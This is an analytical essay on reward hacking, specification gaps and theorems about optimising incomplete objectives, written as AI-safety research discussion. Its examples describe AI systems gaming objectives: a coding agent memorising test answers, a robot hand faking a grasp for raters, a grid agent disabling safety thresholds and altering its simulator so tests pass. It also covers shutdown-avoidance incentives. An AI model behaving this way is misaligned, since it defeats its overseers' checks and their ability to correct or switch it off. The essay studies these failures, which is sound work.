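# Whether rapid growth in AI capability will soon make simple objective functions inadequate

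## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they rest on

Developers build AI systems to score well on an *objective function*, a rule that gives each output or outcome a number. Training, or in some systems a search through possible actions, raises that number. For most of what people want from AI, nobody knows how to write down the full rule, so developers use a stand-in, such as the share of tests that a program passes or the mark that a human rater would probably give an answer. The field has made a lot of progress with stand-ins, but researchers disagree about how much longer they will be adequate.

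One view is that simple objective functions will soon become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable, and that developers will have to replace them with much richer statements of what people value. On this view, the same growth in capability produces systems that can understand those richer statements. The opposing view agrees that simple objectives will become inadequate but doubts that richer ones will solve the problem. A more capable system is also better at satisfying the letter of any objective, simple or rich, so the gap between what developers asked for and what they meant can widen even as systems get better at understanding what they meant.

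### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a language model that can write files and run programs. Developers can train one by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent tries actions and those that earn a higher reward become more likely. Suppose the reward is the share of tests that the agent's code passes. That share is the *stated objective*, meaning the one that supplies the score, and many authors call it the proxy. The *intended objective* is what the people who set the task wanted, whether or not they could have written it down. Here they wanted code that works on inputs nobody thought to test and that a colleague can later read and change.

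A *simple* objective measures few of the things that the intended objective covers. Simplicity in this sense comes in degrees, with no exact cutoff, and does not depend on the length of the formula. The pass rate is simple because it measures only behaviour on the tested inputs.

Suppose there are 20 tests. One version of the agent writes a general routine that passes 17 of them and handles 85% of the inputs that users supply. A more capable version finds the test file and writes a table that pairs each test input with its expected answer. It passes all 20 tests but handles only 5% of users' inputs. The *specification gap* is the difference between how well a system does on the stated objective and how well it does on the intended one. If the intended objective covers only users' inputs and not readability, the gap is zero for the first version (0.85 against 0.85) and 0.95 for the second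 (1.00 against 0.05). Writing the table is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) put the same idea in symbols in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of output $y$ on task $x$ and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for the proxy reward, and they define the "proxy gap" for each output as $r^*(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$ (the specification gap with its sign reversed). They call a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the *ordering* that $r^*$ gives. A proxy can therefore be wrong about every value and do no harm, provided it ranks better outputs above worse ones. In the example, the pass rate ranks the table above the honest routine, so training favors the table.

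If the agent is too weak to find the test file, though, it can only produce honest attempts of varying quality, and the pass rate may rank those well. The tests and the developers' goals are the same as before, but the agent can produce a different set of outputs. A stated objective becomes *inadequate* when further gains in its score no longer bring gains on the intended objective. Whether this happens depends on both the objective and the system's *capability* (how hard a task it can complete). In this example, the pass rate is safe only because the agent can't find the tests. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that a method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system is ignorant of some discoverable fact or has failed to hit on a particular strategy.

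### How a language model gets its objectives

A current language model meets several objectives in succession, and they differ a good deal in how much they measure.

Training starts with next-word prediction. At each position in an enormous body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Doing well requires grammar, many facts and some sense of what the people in the text are trying to achieve, so this one-line formula produces broad ability. It is still a simple measure of useful assistance, because it scores only how closely the model's predictions match what people wrote, so a popular falsehood can score well.

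Then come human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the choice. In the standard set-up that Wang and colleagues describe, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise

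$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The left-hand term is the average score. The right-hand term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, that grows as the model $\pi$ moves further from its starting version, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty implies that the designers trust the reward model less on answers unlike those that raters have seen. Some pipelines replace the human raters with an AI judge, which costs less, but the judge's systematic errors then carry over into the reward.

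People can approve of behavior that fails to accomplish the task, even in a small and closely watched setting. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes a 2017 case in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with rewards from people who watched through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked to the viewers as if it were grasping the ball.

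With *verifiable rewards*, a program replaces the raters and computes the reward by running tests or checking a final answer, as with the coding agent. An advantage is that no learned model scores the output, so flattery can't raise the reward. But the checks are narrow. Wang and colleagues point out that a check on the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess accompanied by invented reasoning.

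A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a grading model applies to an output. For the coding agent, the criteria might be that the code passes the tests, leaves the test file alone, handles empty input and uses sensible names. This measures more than a pass rate does, but it covers only what somebody thought to list. A *constitution* is broader, a long document in ordinary language that states how a model should behave. Developers use it in training, for instance by having a judge model decide which of two answers fits the document better. Whether capable models can work from such a text is a separate empirical question.

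In one sense, all the scored objectives here are simple, because each produces a single number. Wang and colleagues build their main hypothesis, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, on this. They argue that what people want has many dimensions but the score has only one, so many different behaviours must share the same score, and a strongly optimised system will drift toward whichever of them is easiest to produce. The hypothesis organises other people's findings and is not yet a tested law. It also seems to group together objectives that are worth distinguishing, since a number can summarise one consideration or fifty.

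Measured by coverage, the pass rate is the clearest example of a simple objective, and next-word prediction is simple relative to the aim of helping someone. A reward model is harder to place. It may respond to accuracy, tone, length and much else, but nobody chose that mixture or can easily tell what it is. Rubrics and constitutions are the least simple as written statements, but the score a judge derives from them may be much simpler than the document if the judge responds mostly to what is easy to notice. Replacing a pass rate with a constitution therefore may not make the score itself any less simple.

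### Three propositions that are easy to confuse

The forecast that growing capability will soon make simple objectives inadequate, and that richer ones will take their place, contains three separate propositions:

1. A fixed simple objective serves worse as capability rises (the decay claim).
2. More capable systems can work from more complex statements of value (the comprehension claim).
3. The change comes soon (the timing claim).

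The decay claim and the comprehension claim can both be true. The first is about which outputs training makes more likely, and the second is about what a system can work out from a description, so a system can know what its developers meant and still do something else. For example, a coding agent may correctly say that a table of memorised answers is not what the user had in mind, but write the table anyway when it is trained again on the pass rate, because the table passes the tests. Comprehension may even help with the hacking, since an agent that understands what the tester was thinking can better guess what the tests leave out.

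Taylor and colleagues gave an old and plain version of the decay claim. They imagined a system that learns a video game from its score. If it finds glitches that yield enormous scores, it will exploit them and stop playing the game that the programmers cared about, and a smarter learner is better at finding glitches. They didn't think developers could simply remove this problem, because the ability to find loopholes is the same ability that finds solutions the programmers would not have thought of, which is a large part of what makes learning systems useful. Their agenda therefore has two lines of research, one to make goals easier to specify and the other to limit the damage when the specification is wrong anyway.

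Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* that the fault lies in the form of the objective. They examine ethical, legal and safety-based proposals for constraining AI and observe that all of them require decisions that weigh several factors, which may conflict. They concede that utility functions can represent these proposals, but they object to the usual practice of combining all the factors into one quantity and maximising its expected value. They would keep the factors separate, as a vector, and choose actions by a rule that is not a plain weighted sum.

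The coding agent shows why the rule matters. Suppose each output has a test score $T$ between 0 and 1 and an integrity score $S$, which is 1 if the agent left the test file alone and 0 if it did not. Adding them as $0.8T + 0.2S$ ranks a tampering agent that passes every test (0.80) above an honest one that passes 70% of them (0.76). A rule that discards every output with $S$ below 1 before comparing test scores picks the honest agent. Raising the weight on $S$ would also fix this case, but the designer would have to know in advance how much an agent could gain by cheating. Where the main quantity has no ceiling, as with revenue, a capable enough system can gain enough by cheating to make up for the lost integrity score, whatever fixed weight that score has. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the argument for present-day training, saying that learning from a single number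 depends heavily on defining that number accurately.

I find this persuasive as a case against weighted sums. It is weaker as a case for the sufficiency of vectors.

If the agent finds a way to learn the expected answers without touching the test file, $S$ stays at 1 and the honest agent loses again. Adding components closes more of the gap that designers can foresee. How much the remaining gap matters is a question for the mathematics of incomplete objectives.

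Nay writes that greater AI capability "cuts both ways": a more capable system predicts human intentions more accurately, but it also optimises a faulty objective more powerfully. He illustrates the danger with an invented financial agent. Its client first asks it to maximise her expected wealth at retirement, and it takes wild risks because a small chance of a vast fortune raises the average. The designers then tell it to maximise the probability that she retires with a comfortable minimum. A more capable successor meets that target on paper, with holdings that nobody could sell without wrecking their price. Each revision fixes the failure the designers had seen, but the more capable agent finds a new one. The example proves nothing by itself. For evidence, Nay relies on experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who reported *phase transitions*, which are sharp changes in behaviour as capability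 passes some level, with worse performance on the intended objective.

He supports the hopeful half with his own data. He turned United States court opinions into thousands of test questions about fiduciary duty, the obligation to put a person's interests first when managing their affairs. A model from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper answered 27% correctly, worse than chance. OpenAI's newest model in January 2023 scored 78%, and the release before it scored 73%. Comprehension of one complicated human standard therefore rose with capability. But the test measured only reading, and no model had anything to gain by misreading, so the figures support the comprehension claim but are not evidence about the decay claim.

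Nay's interest in law leads to a distinction that matters for the whole dispute, between instructions that a reader interprets and reward functions. "Fix the date parser" is a shorter specification than any test suite, but it isn't simple in the way that a pass rate is. A competent reader understands that it also rules out deleting the parser, breaking the calendar that depends on it or memorising the examples. A reward function has no reader to supply what its author left out.

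Turning words into code fixes one person's reading of them in advance, and people can read the same words differently. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of simple speed limits. On the same driving data, their programs differed significantly in the number and type of citations they issued. The experiment is also a reason to doubt that instructions will solve the problem, because whoever interprets an instruction can fill its gaps wrongly. Nay thinks prompts fall short however powerful the AI is, because people lack the time and clarity to say everything they mean. As a partial remedy, he proposes invoking legal standards, such as fiduciary duty, whose meaning courts have worked out over many cases.

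A model's response to an instruction also depends on dispositions it acquired in earlier training, which used scores. If those scores favoured memorised answers, even a perfect understanding of "fix the date parser" may not be enough. Understanding also doesn't seem to improve at the same rate as problem-solving. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi complained in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user wanted, though this is one user's verdict and not a measurement.

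### How fast capability is growing

Predicting when simple objectives will become inadequate requires knowing how fast capability is growing and how capable a system can become before a given objective fails. Published trend lines measure only the first. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and uses the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March then lowered recent models' values by up to a fifth. By May, METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*,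 listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point beyond which METR considered its tasks unreliable. A November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the earlier plot showed a doubling every four months, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

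The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model depends on the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

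Growth may also be speeding up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after spending August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

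The qualification "well-defined" matters. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer. Simple objectives are also easiest to write in those fields. Models did worse on METR's new judgement tasks. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed to be useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If that pattern holds, models' ability to satisfy a check is growing faster than their ability to judge well where no check exists, which supports the decay claim over the comprehension claim. The inference is loose, since a model can have poor research taste and still recognise that a user wants a working date parser.

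AI does less well on work inside companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, treats such data from OpenAI and Google as proof that METR's horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of its own capability index. Still, the success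 rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast growth from a lower starting point, and a coding agent can find the test file without being as good as an employee.

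## Mathematical results on optimising an incomplete objective

The coding agent with the table of memorised answers gave up something its score didn't measure. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) gave a general reason to expect this. When a system optimises a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

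The argument depends on the variables being connected. If a system can convert an uncounted variable into a counted one, doing so raises its score, and the score doesn't register the loss. The system therefore has an incentive to continue until none of the uncounted variable is left. Without such a connection, it has no incentive to change the uncounted variable.

Capping the score doesn't remove the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* gives the example of the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, with an objective worth 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This objective doesn't account for flooding the workshop. Although the score can't exceed 1, a broom that maximises its *expected* score and is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can still raise that expectation slightly by fetching more water.

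### Four goods and one budget

Suppose people value four goods that share a budget of 100 units, and the true value of an allocation is the sum of the four square roots. Each good has diminishing returns, so its first unit is worth 1 and its hundredth is worth about 0.05. Each good starts at 10 units, with 60 units unspent. The stated objective counts only the first two goods.

Weak and strong optimisers can both spend the unspent units, but only a strong one can take from the goods already in place.

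| Goods counted | Optimiser | Allocation | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None (start) | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6.32 | 12.65 |
| Two | Weak | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 12.65 | 18.97 |
| Two | Strong | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Three | Weak | 30, 30, 30, 10 | 16.43 | 19.59 |
| Three | Strong | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 17.32 | 17.32 |
| Four | Strong | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

While the optimiser still has slack to use, the score and the true value rise together, so the objective appears to work. Once the slack runs out, the same objective becomes inadequate, because further optimisation raises the score from 12.65 to 14.14 but lowers the true value from 18.97 to 14.14.

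Counting a third good helps both optimisers. But the strong optimiser with three goods counted (17.32) still does worse than the weak one with two (18.97), so adding goods to the objective may not make up for an increase in the optimiser's strength if the objective remains incomplete.

The loss here is bounded because the true value cannot fall below zero, and the strong optimiser still leaves the world better than it found it. With logarithms instead of square roots, the loss would have no limit. The weak optimiser's allocation would be worth 11.98, while a strong optimiser that left a hundredth of a unit of each uncounted good would bring the value down to −1.39, and the value would keep falling as that remainder shrank. Square roots suit goods that people can do without, like comments in a program, while logarithms are more realistic for something like oxygen.

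### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the general conditions for unlimited loss. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, and a human's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with each attribute, so increasing one leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and the robot improves the proxy continuously until it reaches or approaches the highest feasible score.

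Their first theorem formalises Russell's argument. If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum in that state. The proof is short. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the objective, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

That alone needn't be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem deals with disaster and has two conditions:

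1. For every level of utility $u$, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least $u$ is *compact*. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This holds regardless of which attributes the proxy counts, how many it counts (short of all) or what algorithm the robot uses. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, it is possible to construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could optimise fully while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

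Diminishing returns usually produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the room it takes up. Under some technical conditions, compactness follows if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the four-goods example, the sensitivity of a good at $x$ units is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, which is 0.158 at 10 units and 0.079 at 40. When the slack runs out, each unit moved from an uncounted good to a counted one therefore destroys about twice as much value as it creates. The loss is limited in the square-root version because a good that falls to its minimum of zero units is worth nothing, whereas with logarithms its value has effectively no lower limit.

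Their own illustration is a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. As long as none is negative, this is the four-goods example in different units, with each good equal to the square of an attribute. The recommender has a different starting point, with high diversity and well-being, and whichever two attributes the proxy counts, optimisation ends with less utility than it started with. The four goods can also lose utility if they start at (10, 10, 30, 30), which has a utility of 17.28, because the strong optimiser still ends at 14.14.

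### The two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Gains on a suitable proxy are then gains in utility, because nothing else changes. In the four-goods example, a strong optimiser under this rule stops at (40, 40, 10, 10), where the weak one did. The rule is difficult to implement because the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust implementation to remain hard.

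The other approach is for the human to change the proxy at regular intervals. Without further assumptions this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an uncounted attribute for a tiny gain on a counted one, so the only guaranteed policy is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it gives up uncounted attributes only when the proxy benefits and never wastes them. It then proves that if the human always counts the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivity, utility rises as long as the world stays near the state for which the human chose them.

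In the example with four goods, value becomes less sensitive to the two counted goods as they grow, so the human swaps in the other two, then later swaps back. All four rise together to 25 each, for the maximum value of 20, though the objective never counts more than two goods at a time. A simple objective revised in time can therefore beat a richer but fixed one, which complicates the idea that simple objectives must be replaced by complex ones.

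But the human has to know which goods matter most at each moment, including those the score leaves out, and the robot has to change the world slowly enough for the human to keep up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the second requirement as an explicit limit on the robot's speed. Combining both remedies guarantees convergence to the best possible state, but it requires both sets of assumptions. The speed limit is harder to meet with a faster and more capable system, unless people also get faster at noticing what has gone wrong.

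### Proxies that can never mislead

The recommender and four-goods examples both assume utility functions of a particular shape. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) assumes much less and examines when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two *policies* (rules for choosing actions) such that one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, they are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never lowers the true reward.

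Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse job above a better one. A proxy that values only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Ignoring differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (3).

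The safe cases depend on the robot either always or never cleaning a given room. If it can also act at random, the proxy that ignores the kitchen becomes hackable. One policy always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, even though the second has the higher true reward.

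A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all randomised policies, a non-constant proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never disagree about a ranking within an open region, their contour lines must be parallel, so they agree everywhere. The result also holds among policies that score nearly the maximum, because that set also contains an open region.

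For a finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually and stop when two policies it ranked differently first become tied.

Whether a pair of rewards is hackable thus depends on which policies are available. Making more policies available can add pairs of policies on which the two rewards disagree but can't remove any. If a more capable agent can do everything a weaker agent could and more, a proxy that was safe for the weaker agent may become hackable, but a hackable proxy can't become safe. This is perhaps the cleanest mathematical version of the decay claim.

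It is also a weak version, because it concerns what could happen, not how likely it is. Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Their definition even counts harmless disagreements, such as when a robot's reward favours washing dishes over solving climate change. They also wrote in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice. Still, they conclude that a reward for a narrow task will invariably be hackable when judged against broad human values. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, and having people check that policy before it is used. This is compatible with the view that a single reward suffices, since some reward may make the desired behaviour optimal and still rank other behaviours wrongly.

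*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls this standard clearly too restrictive and proposes a definition with a threshold. The proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which rules out objectives that were never reasonable. Hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Whether a result counts as hacking therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the reference is the starting allocation in the four-goods example (12.65), the strong optimiser's 14.14 is not hacking. If the reference is the weak optimiser's allocation (18.97), it is. Similarly, a developer comparing a new model with an untrained one could reasonably see progress, while a user comparing it with last year's model saw a decline.

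### How much information a safe objective would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) measure an objective's richness by how much information it carries about what its designer wants, because an objective can include the right things and still get the trade-offs between them wrong.

They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate people. Scoring outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it.

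Their definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. In the first, an agent's policy reflects no knowledge of the world or of anybody's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. They call the best average result of such policies the *contemporary value*, $V_0$, since it is roughly what the designer has before any AI acts. In the second, a supremely capable agent rearranges the world to maximise an objective unrelated to what people want, and the average true reward, $\overline{V}$, is close to zero even in the best case. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, $V^\dagger$, which lies between the two baselines. Catastrophe in this sense means doing substantially worse than leaving things alone, and doesn't have to involve human extinction.

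Now let $r^*$ be the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the proxy that the agent maximises with full knowledge of its environment. The *mutual information* $\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r})$ is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward, and the designer has to supply at least about that many. Marklund and colleagues prove that to keep performance at or above the threshold,

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\mathrm{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2)\right).$$

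The right-hand factor, in which $\overline{\sigma}$ measures how much the results of the arbitrary objective vary, is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The left-hand factor depends on $p_{\mathrm{att}}$. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and $p_{\mathrm{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. Designers write the objective before they know which outcomes will be possible, so they need a contingency plan with about $1/p_{\mathrm{att}}$ safe outcomes, and they must spell out each one.

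The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With a threshold of 0.5 and 0.001 for $\overline{V}+\overline{\sigma}/2$, the right-hand factor is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs, so they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes and that a plan might need millions or billions of them. These figures are illustrative.

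The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about another that is almost identical. Human values and the models that learn them don't satisfy this assumption. The paper also gives a version in which outcomes fall into groups, with the same reward throughout each group. The bound keeps its form but depends on the chance of reaching a *group*. The paper argues that this chance could be just as small, assuming that all outcomes within a group are attainable in the same circumstances. That seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could nearly always produce some set of power-grid logs in which the lights stay on, even though it could hardly ever produce one exact set.

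The bits can also come from sources other than ratings, because the proof allows any message that carries information about what the designer wants. A large body of human writing may carry a lot of this information, and if capable models can extract it, the requirement is easier to meet than it looks. The theorem is best read as a formula for how much information a safe fixed objective would require under stated assumptions, but the important inputs are still unknown.

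Their example of the danger is easier to accept than their claim about terabytes. A utility company rewards a coding agent for reducing the number of outages on its grid and passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. As with Nay's financial agent, patching one failure leaves others, and in their view there are too many to rule out in advance.

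Restricting the agent can make even a poor objective useful. The restricted agent maximises $\lambda$ times the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the harmless uninformed policies. A larger $\lambda$ means harder optimisation. The penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model near its starting version. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any positive budget of bits, some proxy within that budget and some positive $\lambda$ give better results than $V_0$. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, since an agent that optimises too little does nothing useful and one that optimises too much causes a catastrophe.

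The law establishes that a good setting exists, but not how to find it or how much value remains at that setting. Restricting a capable agent also gives up some of the benefit of building it.

### Whether any single ranking will do

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that a correct objective exists but is hard to write down. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, rejects that assumption for decisions that affect who lives and how well. He draws on population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several theorems in this field showing that no complete ranking of populations can respect a short list of widely shared intuitions.

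The simplest uses four conditions. Imagine a small population $A$ whose members all have excellent lives.

- Make everyone in $A$ slightly better off and add a huge crowd of people whose lives are barely worth living. This shouldn't make things worse.
- Now share welfare equally among everyone, at a level slightly above the crowd's. If the crowd is large enough, this is at least as good, because equality matters.
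- Raise everyone slightly, to a level that is still very low. This is clearly better.
- But some population with excellent lives, which we can take to be $A$, is at least as good as any population whose lives are all barely worth living.

The last population is therefore better than $A$, and $A$ is at least as good as the last population. An objective function gives each outcome a number, and the last population's number can't be both higher than $A$'s and no higher than $A$'s, so every objective function violates at least one of the conditions.

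Eckersley argues that learning the objective from people doesn't avoid the conflict between intuitions. If the learned model outputs a complete ranking, that ranking has to violate one of the intuitions, even though the people supplying comparisons may well express all of them. Exchange rates between goals don't work either, because a weighting of total against average well-being that seems sensible for today's population could make the average practically irrelevant in a much larger one.

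He proposes that high-stakes systems use uncertain objectives. One form is a partial ranking, which can leave some pairs of outcomes impossible to compare. He proves that at least two links in the circle then have to be uncertain, since the others would determine a single uncertain link. The other form gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one condition, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. In a circle of $n$ conditions, at least one condition therefore has a probability of violation of $1/n$ or more, which is 25% for the four above. A system that isn't confident enough can ask for supervision.

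This supports replacing strict objective functions, but not because of growing capability. The circle is just as much of a problem for a feeble system or a bureaucracy that follows rigid rules. It also affects rich objectives as much as simple ones, so a constitution that a judge model turns into a complete ranking has the same problem. The theorem has limited practical reach, though, since a date parser, for example, doesn't rank populations, and some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions. Eckersley replies that adopting one now would be irresponsible because there is so little agreement. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with objectives that are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't.

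### How far the assumptions hold

The most pessimistic results concern an objective that is set once and never revised. In practice, developers revise objectives between training runs, and Marklund and colleagues say that fixing the objective in advance is clearly not the best approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its conditions, a proxy repaired with feedback is not hackable in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*. Revision works only while the system does not prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that a system whose score would fall if someone switched it off has an incentive to stop them, and that more capable systems are more likely to find a way to do so. When the institute tried to remove this incentive by making both settings of the switch equally valuable, the resulting system was willing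 to build helpers that ignored the switch.

Another assumption is that the agent reaches the optimum, or gets close. Real training stops early and often produces a worse result. Skalse and colleagues avoid the assumption by considering any improvement, which is why they can establish only that hacking is possible. They do note that hacking can set in suddenly, citing the phase transitions in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's experiments. Ignorance of the world may also restrain an agent. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues, against Russell, that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. That is plausible for an agent that could lose much of its own score by making a mistake, but the broom goes to extremes because it is unsure the cauldron is full. An agent also becomes less ignorant as it becomes more capable.

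The assumption that goods compete is the easiest to question. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* notes that Russell's claim isn't immediately obvious, and that the result might differ if the counted variables need only take plausible values. Many goods also support each other. It is easier to make tidy code pass a test suite, so an agent scored only on tests has some reason to keep its code tidy. If the two counted goods couldn't function without 10 units of each uncounted one, the strong optimiser would stop at (40, 40, 10, 10).

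Greater capability may also enlarge the budget. Suppose the strong optimiser doubles the available units to 200. It then ends at (100, 100, 0, 0), worth 20, which is more than the weak optimiser achieved, although two of the goods have disappeared. With logarithms, no increase in the budget would compensate for their loss. Whether growing capability makes an incomplete objective worse overall therefore depends on how replaceable the neglected goods are and how thoroughly the system neglects them.

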